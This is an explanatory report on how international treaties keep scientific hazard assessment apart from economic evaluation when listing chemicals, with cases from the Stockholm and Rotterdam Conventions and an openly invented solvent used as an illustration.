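# Separating hazard assessment from socioeconomic evaluation in treaty listing procedures

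## What a listing decision contains and where economic facts can enter it

Many international treaties set out duties in their main text, such as a ban on production or a permit requirement for trade, and name the chemicals, drugs, wastes or species to which those duties apply in an annex or schedule. Listing an item means adding it to the annex, which makes the duties apply to it. The Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of the treaty's member states, usually makes this decision, often on the advice of an expert review committee.

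Some procedures split this decision into two steps. Experts first conclude whether the item is dangerous, and the cost of control and the availability of substitutes are considered only afterwards. Other procedures consider these questions together, and a few laws forbid the decision-maker to consider cost at all. The drafters of a treaty that lists AI capabilities would have to choose among these designs.

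### Why treaties keep lists, and what listing does

A treaty can work to some extent without a list. The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), in the Centre for International Law's text, deals with chemicals that resist breakdown, build up in living tissue and travel far from where they are released. Under Article 3, a government that already screens new pesticides and industrial chemicals must aim to prevent the production of any new one with those characteristics, whether or not the COP has named it. But a general rule like this leaves each government to judge for itself which chemicals qualify. A list settles that question for the chemicals on it. The entry for the insecticide aldrin in the annexes of the Stockholm Convention (2019) gives a name, a registry number, and a line each for production and use, so a customs officer can apply it without knowing any toxicology.

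Lists also have to grow as knowledge grows. The Stockholm Convention started with twelve substances, and its parties have since added more than twenty. They would probably not have added so many if each addition had required renegotiating and ratifying the main text. Treaties often allow a shorter procedure for amending annexes. The University of Oregon's *Amendment of Annexes 2 and 3 and Table 1 to the Agreement* describes the procedure under the agreement on African-Eurasian migratory waterbirds. Two thirds of the parties present and voting can change an annex, and after ninety days the change binds every party that has not entered a reservation.

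The legal effect of a listing depends on the list. Under the Stockholm Convention, each party must eliminate its production and use of a chemical in Annex A, subject to any exemptions, and may import it only for sound disposal or for a use that the annex permits. Parties must restrict, rather than eliminate, the production and use of a chemical in Annex B. A listing under the Rotterdam Convention is less strict still, since it bans nothing and only makes trade in the chemical subject to a prior informed consent procedure. Even so, the IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible* reports that the Rotterdam parties could not agree at their 2025 meeting to list the pesticide chlorpyrifos, which the Stockholm Convention already governs.

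A listing also does not always bind every member at once. The Stockholm COP added the insecticide endosulfan to Annex A in 2011, but the amendment came into force for Canada only on 1 August 2022 (Government of Canada, 2022). The convention allows this by treating a state that has not agreed to be bound for a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical.

### Hazard, exposure, risk and cost

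IUPAC's glossary entry *hazard* defines a hazard as a set of inherent properties that make a substance or process capable of causing harm. Exposure is contact with that substance or process, including how much reaches people or wildlife, how often and for how long. *Fundamental Toxicology* quotes a 2003 definition of risk from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development as the probability of an adverse effect under specified circumstances of exposure. Regulators generally also consider the severity of the effect.

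Velorine, an invented solvent that workshops use to degrease metal parts, illustrates the difference. Studies show that it causes liver cancer, and the best estimate is one extra case per 1,000 people for each milligram per cubic metre in the air they breathe over the long term. Five thousand workers breathe air containing 2 milligrams per cubic metre, so each has a risk of 2 in 1,000 and ten cases are expected. A million people who live near the workshops breathe air containing 0.002 milligrams per cubic metre, so each has a risk of 2 in a million and two cases are expected. The hazard is the same for both groups, but each worker's risk is a thousand times higher than each resident's.

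Now suppose that a ban on velorine would cost €60 million over the same period. Because that cost has no bearing on how velorine affects the liver, it belongs in the socioeconomic evaluation, which weighs the costs of control, the benefits of continued use and the alternatives. An alternative is any other substance, process or practice that serves the same purpose. Here, one might be washing the parts in hot water and detergent.

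The ban would avoid twelve cases at a cost of €5 million each. Sealed machines that cut the workers' exposure by 90 per cent might cost €9 million and avoid nine cases, at €1 million each. Choosing the ban instead would cost €51 million more and avoid three more cases, at €17 million each. Some people would still want the ban, and the sums would change again if the detergent poisoned rivers. None of this would change the finding that velorine causes cancer.

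Officials often call the scientific stage of a listing procedure a hazard assessment even when it also estimates risk. It is useful to check which of the two a treaty requires, because only a risk estimate depends on knowing how people use the substance.

### Five points of entry

Economic facts can enter a listing procedure through the nomination criteria, the scientific assessment, the expert recommendation, the political decision, or the exemptions and controls that follow.

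Someone has to propose velorine for listing before it is studied closely, and the treaty's criteria determine what counts as an adequate proposal. The criteria can be limited to properties such as persistence and toxicity, or they could also require that the substance be traded internationally in quantity or that a substitute exist. Production volume is hard to classify as a hazard criterion or an economic one, because a large tonnage suggests both wide exposure and a large industry that a listing could harm.

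Scientific assessors legitimately need some economic facts. The 2 milligrams in the workshop air depend on how much velorine the firms buy and what machines they run, and a forecast of exposure under sealed machines depends on who will install them. But economic facts can also bias the assessment. No study could detect two extra cancers among a million people, so assessors extrapolate the residents' figure from much higher doses. If they used a different curve, with a threshold below which velorine has no effect, the residents' risk would be zero. An assessor who knows about the €60 million might find that curve more persuasive, and the written assessment could adopt it without mentioning money.

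At the recommendation stage, experts turn findings into advice. When the Stockholm COP listed endosulfan, it had a risk profile and a risk management evaluation (both explained in the next section), and it took note of the review committee's advice to list the chemical with specific exemptions. A committee that recommends exemptions has already formed a view about which uses are hard to give up.

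Governments make the political decision and can raise jobs, trade or any other concern unless the treaty prevents it. Some bodies try to limit how economic concerns are raised. Under the principles of Codex Alimentarius, the intergovernmental body that sets international food standards, concerns about economic interests and trade should be backed by quantifiable data, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. If the scientific finding is already public, a delegation that opposes listing velorine has to argue openly that it should stay on sale even though it causes cancer.

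Exemptions come last and can be very specific. In the Stockholm Convention annexes, the pesticide ingredient alpha-hexachlorocyclohexane has no exemptions for production or use. Chlordane, another pesticide, has a list of exempt uses, from killing termites in buildings and dams to treating plywood adhesives. Under Article 4 of the Centre for International Law's text, a party registers for the exemptions it wants, and a registration lapses five years after the listing takes effect for that chemical. The COP may extend it by up to five years at a time, and the party must justify its continuing need before any review. Once no party remains registered for a type of exemption, no party can register for it again. The five-year rule covers only specific exemptions. The entry for the industrial chemical PFOS in the UK government's *Amendments Annexes Stockholm Convention Persistent Organic Pollutants*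 (2024) also has an "acceptable purpose" category, so a listed substance can keep some uses on easier terms.

The later an economic fact enters, the more visible it tends to be. By the exemption stage, the danger is on record, and anyone who wants to keep using velorine has to name the use and defend it. A cost consideration hidden in the nomination criteria or the choice of a curve can keep the substance off the agenda altogether, and outsiders may never learn why. But when economic facts enter late, a committee can spend years assessing a substance that no government was ever going to ban.

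### Separation in time, between bodies and by law

People who want science kept apart from economics may have quite different arrangements in mind.

Separation in time, which makes a procedure two-stage, means that the hazard assessment is complete before the socioeconomic evaluation begins. The same people can do both, as when the Stockholm review committee sent the COP both the risk profile and the risk management evaluation for endosulfan. The weakness is that experts who will soon write about the cost of a ban can guess at that cost while they assess the hazard.

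Separation between bodies means assigning the two tasks to different organisations or committees. In the United States in the early 1970s, for example, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) assessed workplace dangers, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set the legal limits. This arrangement implies no particular order, because two bodies can also work at the same time.

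A legal bar, found in some United States statutes, forbids the decision-maker to consider cost at a given step. A single agency can then do all the work but must leave the €60 million out of its reasons for listing velorine, though the same law may allow it to consider that cost when choosing the controls. Because the bar applies to the agency's reasons, a court can enforce it only as far as the agency discloses them.

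A procedure can combine all of these or have just one.

### The Red Book of 1983

The modern distinction between assessing risk and deciding how to regulate it developed from US disputes in the 1970s over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Critics accused federal agencies of skewing their risk estimates to support decisions they had already made. Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the two functions, and in 1983 the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators call the Red Book.

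In the National Academies' *Summary* of that report, the study committee defined risk assessment as the use of the factual base to describe the health effects of exposure to hazardous materials and situations. An assessment has up to four steps:

- Hazard identification: does velorine cause liver cancer?
- Dose-response assessment: how many cases follow from each milligram?
- Exposure assessment: how much do workers and residents breathe, before or after controls?
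- Risk characterisation: how many people will fall ill, and how sure is anyone of the number?

Risk management then weighs the policy options, combining the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns. The €60 million belongs at this stage. The Red Book therefore separates assessing risk from deciding how to respond to it. Identifying the hazard is only the first step of the scientific assessment, so a treaty that moves from hazard directly to costs makes the separation earlier than the committee did.

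Others had wanted to go further, and *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the third chapter of the National Academies' report, describes their proposals. In 1975 Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court" in which impartial scientists would hear opposing experts and rule only on the facts. In 1978 the White House science office described two stages of regulation, one to characterise the risk and one to evaluate the options. A 1980 bill from Representative William Wampler would have created a council of fifteen full-time scientists whose findings would bind the agencies. An industry group preferred an advisory panel under the National Academy of Sciences.

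In the closest thing to a trial of these ideas, the Food and Drug Administration asked a board of three independent scientists to review the safety of the sweetener aspartame. The result was not encouraging, because the process took over a year and the agency's commissioner then rejected the board's conclusion.

The committee accepted the distinction but did not endorse the new institutions. The first of the National Academies' *Recommendations* is that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. The committee argued that if economic considerations even appear to have shaped the science, the assessment loses credibility and the decision may lose legitimacy.

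It gave several reasons against separate institutions. The survey of agencies found no clear evidence that the degree of administrative separation affected such influence. Assessors need to know which controls are under discussion before they can project exposures, and managers need to learn from the assessors how uncertain the numbers are. Separation also tends to cause delay.

The deepest objection was that the science itself involves many choices that the data do not settle. The committee called the principles behind these choices "risk assessment policy". In 1980 an advisory panel had criticised the Environmental Protection Agency for using a single model to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. The panel treated the choice of model as a scientific question, while the agency's staff thought a cautious policy choice had already settled it. The velorine curve raises the same issue. The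 committee argued that moving the assessors to a separate body would move such choices there too, and that body would then have to answer for them politically.

The committee therefore recommended that agencies write a full risk assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and that the assessment distinguish evidence from inference. An independent scientific panel would review the assessment before the public process started, even if the agency planned not to regulate, but the panel's opinion would not bind the agency. In an emergency, the agency could act first and submit its assessment promptly afterwards. A new national board would draft uniform guidelines specifying in advance how assessors should handle gaps in the data.

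The evidence for these conclusions was thin, as the committee acknowledged. It had little data, relied heavily on its members' experience, and looked mainly at how four American agencies had behaved in the 1970s. The committee found no advantage in separate institutions, but this does not show that there is none. It also excluded other countries because it judged their institutions too different to compare. Treaty bodies differ even more, since the governments that vote on a listing may also have nominated the experts. Later critics have questioned whether anyone can draw the distinction at all, a dispute discussed in a separate section below.

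International food regulation is close to the committee's position. The Codex principles, in FAO's text, require a "functional separation" of risk assessment and risk management but treat interaction between assessors and managers as essential. Codex Alimentarius' *Working principles for risk analysis for food safety for application by governments* (2020) calls for that separation only "to the degree practicable". Under a related set of FAO principles, which bears on the problem of the curve, risk managers should preferably work with assessors to set guidelines for value judgements before an assessment starts. For velorine, that would mean choosing between the straight line and the threshold before anyone had worked out what a ban would cost.

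## Risk profile and socioeconomic evaluation under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention puts the hazard assessment and the socioeconomic evaluation in separate annexes, and Article 8 requires its review committee to finish the first before starting the second. The two are separated only in time, because the same 31 experts, all government nominees, write both documents.

### From nomination to listing

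Any party can nominate a chemical by sending the treaty's Secretariat the information that Annex D requires. This information covers the chemical's identity and four properties: persistence, bioaccumulation (build-up in living tissue), potential for long-range transport, and adverse effects on people or the environment. A chemical is persistent if its half-life is longer than two months in water or six months in soil or sediment, and bioaccumulative if its concentration in aquatic species is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. Other evidence can also establish either property. Annex D does not cover price, jobs or substitutes. Velorine, the invented degreasing solvent, causes cancer, but the committee would set aside a nomination unless the solvent also persisted, accumulated in living tissue and could travel long distances.

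If the chemical passes this screening, the committee drafts a risk profile under Annex E and circulates it for comment. It then decides whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause significant adverse effects that warrant global action. Under Article 8, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at this point. The committee must reach a positive decision before it asks governments and observers for the information in Annex F and writes the risk management evaluation. Finally, it recommends whether the COP should consider listing the chemical, in which annex, and with what exemptions.

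The COP must take "due account" of the committee's recommendation and decide in a precautionary manner, but it does not have to follow the recommendation. It can also revive a nomination that the committee has twice rejected at screening.

### What the two annexes cover

An Annex E risk profile develops the screening data further and adds, as far as possible:

- production quantities and locations, uses, and releases to the environment
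- a hazard assessment for the effects of concern, including interactions with other chemicals
- how the chemical moves and breaks down in the environment
- monitoring data
- exposure near the sources and, in particular, far away from them
- existing national and international evaluations, and the chemical's status under other treaties

An Annex F evaluation looks at the full range of control options, from better management to elimination. Its indicative list includes:

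- how well each measure would reduce the risk, whether it is feasible, and its costs, including environmental and health costs
- the feasibility, cost, efficacy, risk, availability and accessibility of alternatives
- effects on health, agriculture, biodiversity, the economy and society
- waste and disposal, including old pesticide stocks and contaminated sites
- public information, the capacity for control and monitoring, and controls that countries already have

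Assessors therefore receive production and use data one stage before the socioeconomic evaluation. They need the data to estimate exposure, but the same figures also show the size of the industry at stake. Annex F also involves a good deal of science. For example, a toxicologist has to judge whether the detergent that replaces velorine is toxic.

The Annex E stage is formally a risk assessment because it considers the likely effects of one kind of exposure, but in practice it is often closer to a hazard assessment. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025), the committee typically evaluates persistence, bioaccumulation, long-range transport and toxicity separately, then infers that a chemical that meets all four criteria will do harm far from its source.

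### Origins in the 1998 UNECE protocol

The thresholds are older than the convention. In 1998, European and North American governments adopted a regional protocol on the same group of pollutants under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Their accompanying decision on proposing new substances used the same half-lives in water and soil and the same factor of 5,000. A government proposing a substance also had to submit a risk profile along with what it knew about alternatives and the costs and benefits of using them.

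The UN Environment Programme's Governing Council launched the global negotiations in February 1997. A Criteria Expert Group worked on the criteria and procedure for adding chemicals. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026) lists two sessions of this group between the first and third negotiating sessions. The convention kept the regional thresholds but left the economic information to a later stage, so a government can now nominate a chemical without knowing what replacing it would cost.

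### Chlorpyrifos, 2021 to 2025

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide used on farms, on livestock and in buildings, and it can harm children's developing brains. The European Union nominated it in 2021, and the committee agreed in January 2022 that it met the screening criteria. That September the committee put off a decision on the risk profile because some members questioned how severe the effects were. It adopted the profile in October 2023.

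The arguments about cost came at the next meeting, in September 2024, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024) describes. Caren Rauert, the German member who drafted the risk management evaluation, reported that alternatives existed for every use and that 42 countries had already banned the chemical. Seven members favoured a listing with no exemptions. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, objected that the draft ignored parties' existing exemption requests and the cost of applying the alternatives in developing countries. An observer from China said that the alternatives were three to four times as expensive and worked less well. John Mumbo of Kenya wanted time to test them in tropical conditions.

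Peter Dawson of New Zealand, who chaired the committee, reminded members that any exemption needed a scientific basis and pointed to China's written submissions as an example. Mumbo asked how countries without the capacity to produce such papers were supposed to comply. The committee then recommended a listing in Annex A with exemptions for seven uses: controlling pests of rice, citrus, peanuts and sugarcane; locusts; cattle ticks; and termites and borers in building foundations. Five of the seven match requests that China, India and Kenya had made beforehand, although the Chinese and Indian requests for public health uses did not succeed.

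Other requests for exemptions also failed. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon asked why an exemption for weevils in cotton had disappeared from the draft. Bondi Nyuma Gevao of Sierra Leone had requested one for maize but was still waiting for details from his ministry. The chair of the drafting group replied that the group had discussed both crops thoroughly and agreed that affordable alternatives were available. Gevao said he represented 52 countries and that they might request the maize exemption at the COP. Dawson observed that the COP could agree to more exemptions.

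Parties requested exemptions for chlorpyrifos at the twelfth COP, in Geneva in 2025. They ruled out a general exemption for agriculture and instead negotiated over particular combinations of crop and pest. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) records that many delegations cited food security and a lack of alternatives that had proved effective in their own countries. Requests were still coming in on 2 May, including one from Russia for rapeseed and one from Costa Rica for pineapple, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* (2025). The COP adopted the listing on 4 May.

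Down To Earth counted 22 exempted uses in the COP's decision, compared with the seven the committee had recommended. Eighteen are for crops, including cotton and maize, and the other four are for leaf-cutting ants, locusts, cattle ticks and wood preservation in foundations. The count understates the change because an exemption for one crop can cover several pests. The committee had recommended an exemption for beetles on sugarcane, but the COP's sugarcane exemption covers five kinds of pest. The exemption for soya beans, which the committee had not recommended, covers ten.

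### Why the COP added exemptions

The same COP also listed two groups of industrial chemicals, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), which make plastics flexible, and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, which repel water and grease. Parties asked for extra exemptions for both groups and for chlorpyrifos. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that most of the added uses were either unknown to the committee when it made its recommendation or ones it had reviewed and found unnecessary.

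Some uses of a chemical go unidentified because the relevant information is not collected or shared. At the committee's autumn 2025 meeting, Timo Seppälä of Finland explained that several countries had investigated their own uses only after the committee had made its recommendation. Some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information at all. Many end users do not know which chemicals they are using. A car has up to 9,000 components, and chemical suppliers often disclose what is in them only when the law requires it. Xiao suggested that governments ask for exemptions "just in case" because they cannot tell whether they will need them. Military uses of MCCPs became known in this way at the COP, and one of the resulting exemptions covers paint for ammunition until 2041.

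The cotton and maize requests were different because the committee had considered and rejected both. Lamin Jaiteh of the Gambia attributed this to the two bodies' roles, saying that the committee recommends exemptions on scientific grounds, while the COP also has political considerations. Aoudou, whose cotton request had failed, welcomed the COP's flexibility and said that the committee had disregarded some requests despite political, administrative and scientific evidence for them. He is due to preside over the next COP, so the two bodies are fairly closely linked.

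Critics objected that exemptions added at the COP bypassed the committee's review. One observer, quoted by Down To Earth from the International Institute for Sustainable Development's coverage, asked why industry would bother with the committee when it could come to the COP and "avoid scientific scrutiny". IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against pollutants, complained that parties had added many exemptions without review or justification. A South African observer said that the COP seemed to have undone the committee's work, and wanted any party seeking an exemption to prove that it had assessed several alternatives. In an interview for *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* (Krishnamurthy, 2025), Giulia Carlini of the Center for International Environmental Law argued that claims that alternatives are lacking often hide economic interests, and that firms have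 no incentive to produce safer substitutes until a rule restricts the harmful chemical.

Dawson replied that asking for additional exemptions is the parties' prerogative, but noted that the committee had had little time to review all the uses. A United States observer went further, saying that parties do not have to justify their need for a specific exemption. In her view the aim is to "turn off the tap" in the long run, and the committee should worry less about small uses.

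Dawson is right as a matter of law, since Article 8 leaves the decision to the COP, but he does not address the complaint, which is about evidence. Article 8 has no step that sends a late request back to the committee, so the COP can add a use to the annex in May on the same terms whether experts rejected it the previous September or have never heard of it. It is harder to say whether firms exploit this deliberately. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, some members could not tell whether the main problem was poor outreach to industry or industry's unwillingness to help a process that might ban its products.

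### Reopening UV-328

UV-328 protects plastics and coatings from sunlight. The COP listed it in Annex A in 2023, with exemptions for uses such as vehicle parts and blood-collection tubes. Two years later, Ethiopia asked the COP to reopen the entry and add an exemption for tape and adhesives in aircraft. The COP had never before reopened an entry to add an exemption.

The committee had expected manufacturers to switch to alternatives before the listing took effect, but some had not. Many countries were awaiting aircraft that contained UV-328, and accepting delivery could have put them in breach of the ban. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that several parties had opted out of the UV-328 listing. These opt-outs are probably the best argument for granting exemptions generously, because a party with an exemption must still give up every other use of the chemical, while a party that has opted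 out need not give up any.

Before the decision, Carlini warned that a new exemption would invite parties to reopen other old listings, and said airlines' economic interests appeared to be behind the request. Delegates also worried that industry would stop engaging before listing decisions if it could get them changed afterwards, and that reopening listings could encourage anti-competitive practices. A supplier that had paid to replace UV-328 on time would be competing with one that had not.

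The COP granted the exemption but tried to limit its effect as a precedent. The exemption covers use but not new production, and it expires no later than the end of 2030. Parties that rely on it must report each year, and the committee will assess the reports. In a linked decision, the COP "strongly urges" parties not to use the amendment procedure again to add exemptions after the committee and the COP have considered a chemical, but this is not binding and the procedure remains available. By autumn 2025, makers of semiconductors and medical devices were finding Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant that the COP had also listed in 2023, in their supply chains.

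### The dispute over brominated dioxins

Brominated dioxins and furans form when people burn or recycle plastics that contain brominated flame retardants, and during some metal smelting. Industry does not make them for sale. The POPs Review Committee's *Second draft RP PBDD Fs and PBCDD Fs* records that Switzerland proposed them for Annex C, which requires parties to reduce unintentional releases. The proposal also covers compounds that contain both bromine and chlorine. The committee agreed in 2024 that the group met the screening criteria.

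Several members expected the 2025 discussion of the risk profile for brominated dioxins to be easy. The treaty had covered chlorinated dioxins from the start, mostly the same measures would control the brominated ones, and several participants stressed that action would cost little. But data were scarce, partly because nobody has a commercial reason to study a by-product. Up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, and for many of them the drafters relied on "read-across", inferring the toxicity of an untested compound from that of a similar one.

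Xiao, Amit Raj of India and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing. Xiao and Raj objected that the profile contained no risk quotient, an estimate of the risk that the compounds pose after travelling long distances. Their demand has some basis in the treaty, since Annex E covers likely effects from long-range transport. Long-serving members answered that demonstrating the whole chain from transport to exposure to harm is nearly impossible, which is why the committee must proceed without full certainty under Article 8. One of them could recall only one pollutant with such evidence. If the committee had always required a risk quotient, it would probably have listed far fewer chemicals.

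Xiao also objected on cost, saying that existing controls on chlorinated dioxins already dealt with the brominated ones, and that monitoring brominated dioxins specifically would be very expensive and add little. Costs and monitoring capacity are both Annex F items, so strictly speaking this argument came a stage too early, as did the other side's argument that action would be cheap. It is unclear how much either argument mattered, because Xiao also had scientific objections, including the lack of studies on cancer in humans. Some participants suspected that the real worry was the next stage, when the committee might recommend controls on flame retardants in plastics. They offered no proof, but separating the stages only in time does allow concerns about the later stage to influence the earlier one.

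Dawson suggested adopting the profile and amending it later if new information required it. Fifteen of the thirty members present spoke in favour. Xiao refused to accept the profile and opposed any vote, although the committee had settled its disagreements over endosulfan by majority vote more than a decade earlier. The committee deferred the decision for a year, so the next COP will have no new chemical to list, for the first time since 2009. IPEN's *Chemical review panel delays action highly toxic substances threatening health and environment* called the delay extremely disappointing.

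Accounts differ on what the members disagreed about. The Secretariat's press release, *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (BRS Conventions, 2025), states that the members agreed that the substances met all the criteria and failed to reach consensus only on whether global controls were warranted. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that they could not agree on whether the criteria for long-range transport and harm to human health were met. If the Secretariat is right, the disagreement was over whether action was "warranted". Article 8 puts that judgement at the end of the scientific stage, but it is hard to say whether action is warranted without some thought about what the action would be.

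In March 2026 the Stockholm Convention's *Invitation to submit comments on the draft risk profile* opened a new round of comments. According to the Emirati news agency WAM's *اجتماع أممي مرتقب في روما يبحث التأثيرات السلبية للملوثات العضوية الثابتة*, the evidence in the revised profile includes residues in pilot whales off the Faroe Islands and in Antarctic soil, and estimates that dietary exposure exceeds the European weekly limit, especially among young children. The committee was due to meet in Rome on 21–25 September 2026 to consider the revised profile.

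### Collecting economic information earlier

Late exemptions and reopened listings suggest that the Annex F stage misses too much, and the committee spent much of its 2025 meeting on the problem. Seppälä and a Canadian observer saw advantages in a two-year Annex F stage for some chemicals. An aerospace industry body agreed that the stage was too short. Its members' internal reviews tend to identify many uses at first, and the number falls as members talk to their suppliers, so a shorter deadline probably produces more exemption requests.

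Members from the Netherlands, Germany and Argentina suggested contacting industry during the Annex D or Annex E stage. This might well produce better data, but it would also involve the affected companies while the committee was still deciding whether the chemical was dangerous. Some companies will be involved that early anyway. In 2026 Norway nominated the flame retardant DBDPE, which has largely replaced one that the COP listed in 2017. According to the nomination, the EU imports 10,000 to 100,000 tons of it a year. The National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* advises companies to identify critical uses and to check whether their data could support an exemption request, even though DBDPE has only been nominated.

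Xiao was more sceptical about early collection. In his experience, data are easier to get once there is a legal duty to disclose them. Information on MCCPs, for example, was hard to find before the listing. If he is right, some late requests are unavoidable, and expert review of exemptions after a listing may do more good than a longer evaluation before it. The committee already does some of this. It is reviewing the remaining uses of PFOS, and the COP has asked it to report on the MCCP exemptions.

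The 2025 meeting ended by calling for suggestions by 31 March 2026 and setting up a working group to redesign the information form. A British observer questioned whether it made sense to use one form to ask how to improve another. The agenda for September 2026 included the dioxin profile and ways to improve Annex F submissions.

### The record up to 2025

By October 2025 the COP had listed all 22 pollutants that the committee had recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Bulletin had given the same total a year earlier, before the three listings of 2025, so the exact number is doubtful. Neither report mentions the COP rejecting a recommendation. The Rotterdam Convention's parties, by contrast, have repeatedly refused to list chemicals that their own experts recommended.

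Science does not settle listing decisions under the Stockholm Convention by itself. Difficult chemicals can stall in the committee before reaching the COP. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, close relatives of the MCCPs, spent ten years under review before the committee recommended listing them. Governments that dislike a listing can also protect their interests through exemptions or by opting out. Without these options, they would have more reason to block listings.

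The best-documented examples of the COP widening the exemptions are from 2025, when it did so for all three chemicals and for UV-328. It does not always widen them. In 2019 the committee recommended listing PFHxS, another group of fluorinated industrial chemicals, without exemptions, and the COP did so in 2022.

The number of exemptions is not a good measure of what a listing achieves. The chlorpyrifos listing exempts 22 uses, but not the public health uses that China and India had wanted to keep, and specific exemptions lapse unless the COP extends them. The amount of the chemical that each exempted use consumes matters more. The COP described the quantities of UV-328 in aircraft as low, but the quantities of chlorpyrifos used on rice, wheat, maize and cotton may not be.

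## Chrysotile asbestos and listing by consensus under the Rotterdam Convention

A government that objects to a listing under the Stockholm Convention can ask for an exemption or opt out, but the Rotterdam Convention allows neither. Its parties adopt each listing by consensus, and the listing then binds all of them, so a government that objects has to block it for everyone. This is why chrysotile (white asbestos) has come before ten successive meetings of the Conference of the Parties and is still not listed.

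### What a Rotterdam listing requires

The convention dates from 1998 and has 167 parties. It grew out of a voluntary scheme that helped countries decide whether to import chemicals that others had banned or severely restricted. According to the treaty text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2004), each party has nine months from receiving the official guidance on a listed chemical to tell the Secretariat whether it will accept, refuse or set conditions on future imports. Exporting countries must then make their exporters comply with that decision. A country that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a domestic producer.

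If a country does not say whether it accepts imports of a listed chemical, exporters must eventually stop shipping it there for a year, unless the chemical is registered there, has been used there without a ban, or the country expressly agrees to the shipment. Builders have used chrysotile in so many countries that this rule would probably stop few shipments. Listing also adds labelling requirements, but countries can still choose to import the chemical.

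### From a national ban to the COP

Suppose that Chile and Latvia each ban velorine. Each has ninety days to notify the Secretariat. Once the Secretariat has complete notifications from two different regions, it sends them to the Chemical Review Committee, whose members are experts designated by governments. The committee tests them against Annex II of the convention. It has to:

- confirm that the government acted to protect health or the environment
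- establish that the government relied on a risk evaluation that used sound data and reflected conditions in its own country
- consider whether the ban reduces use and risk, whether the reasons for it apply elsewhere, and whether international trade in the chemical continues

The committee must also bear in mind that intentional misuse is not in itself an adequate reason to list a chemical.

This test considers risk rather than hazard alone, but the committee checks that two governments assessed the risk properly at home instead of working out how much cancer velorine causes worldwide. The test does not consider the €60 million cost of a ban. Continuing trade is an economic fact, but it counts in favour of listing because an import procedure is little use for a chemical that nobody ships. A notification "may" include an assessment of socioeconomic effects and information on alternatives,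 but Annex II does not ask the committee to weigh either. Economics could still influence the process earlier, since a government that depends on velorine exports is unlikely to ban velorine and therefore unlikely to submit a notification.

If the notifications pass, the committee recommends listing and drafts a guidance document for importing countries. If its members cannot agree, it can decide by a two-thirds vote. Under Article 22, the COP can add a chemical to Annex III, the list itself, only by consensus, though it can amend the other annexes by a three-quarters vote when consensus fails.

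### Chrysotile from 2002 to 2025

Chrysotile is used mainly in cement products. It made up about 94 per cent of world asbestos consumption in the mid-2000s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 October 2006*. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* notes that the World Health Organization states that chrysotile causes mesothelioma, asbestosis and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary.

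An interim committee first recommended chrysotile in February 2002, along with four other forms of asbestos, for the voluntary procedure that ran until the treaty took effect. Governments accepted the other four in 2003 but put off chrysotile, and they still could not agree on it when they met on 18 and 19 September 2004. This delay mattered because the first COP opened the next day, and Article 8 required it to list every chemical already in the voluntary procedure that met the requirements for listing. Article 7 lets the COP decide "whether" to list later candidates.

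The permanent committee repeated the recommendation in February 2005 and adopted a guidance document a year later, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos*. It had supporting documents from Australia, Chile, Latvia, Switzerland and the European Community.

The COP took up the recommendation in October 2006. Canada argued that the COP was a body for policy decisions and opposed listing for the time being, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 October 2006* (2006) records. Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan, Iran, Peru, India and Russia supported Canada and called for solid scientific evidence of the risks. Ukraine and Iran also wanted to wait for more information on substitutes, saying the known ones were more hazardous. New Zealand suggested listing chrysotile at once and delaying the legal effect, but the parties could not agree on that either.

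At the end of the meeting, the COP agreed that chrysotile satisfied the Annex II criteria and that the committee had followed the correct procedure, but did not list the mineral. Kyrgyzstan, with Russian support, complained that even this wording gave the committee's recommendation too much weight and reduced the COP's powers.

Two years later the COP postponed the matter again. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *End of the Road for the Rotterdam Convention*, a campaigner's account, reports that a spokesperson for the negotiators said the science had been confirmed but political deadlock had prevented consensus.

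In June 2011 the COP came close to listing chrysotile. India, which had always claimed that there was too little data on the health risks, announced that it would support listing and received a standing ovation, according to Down To Earth's *Asbestos toxic, says India*. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Vietnam were still opposed, and India agreed to chair a small group to persuade them. Then Canada, which had been silent in the opening debate, said that it could not join the consensus. Kenya asked why. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 June 2011* (2011), Canada replied that it had promoted the safe and controlled use of chrysotile at home and abroad. The European Union asked why the consent procedure would not contribute to such use.

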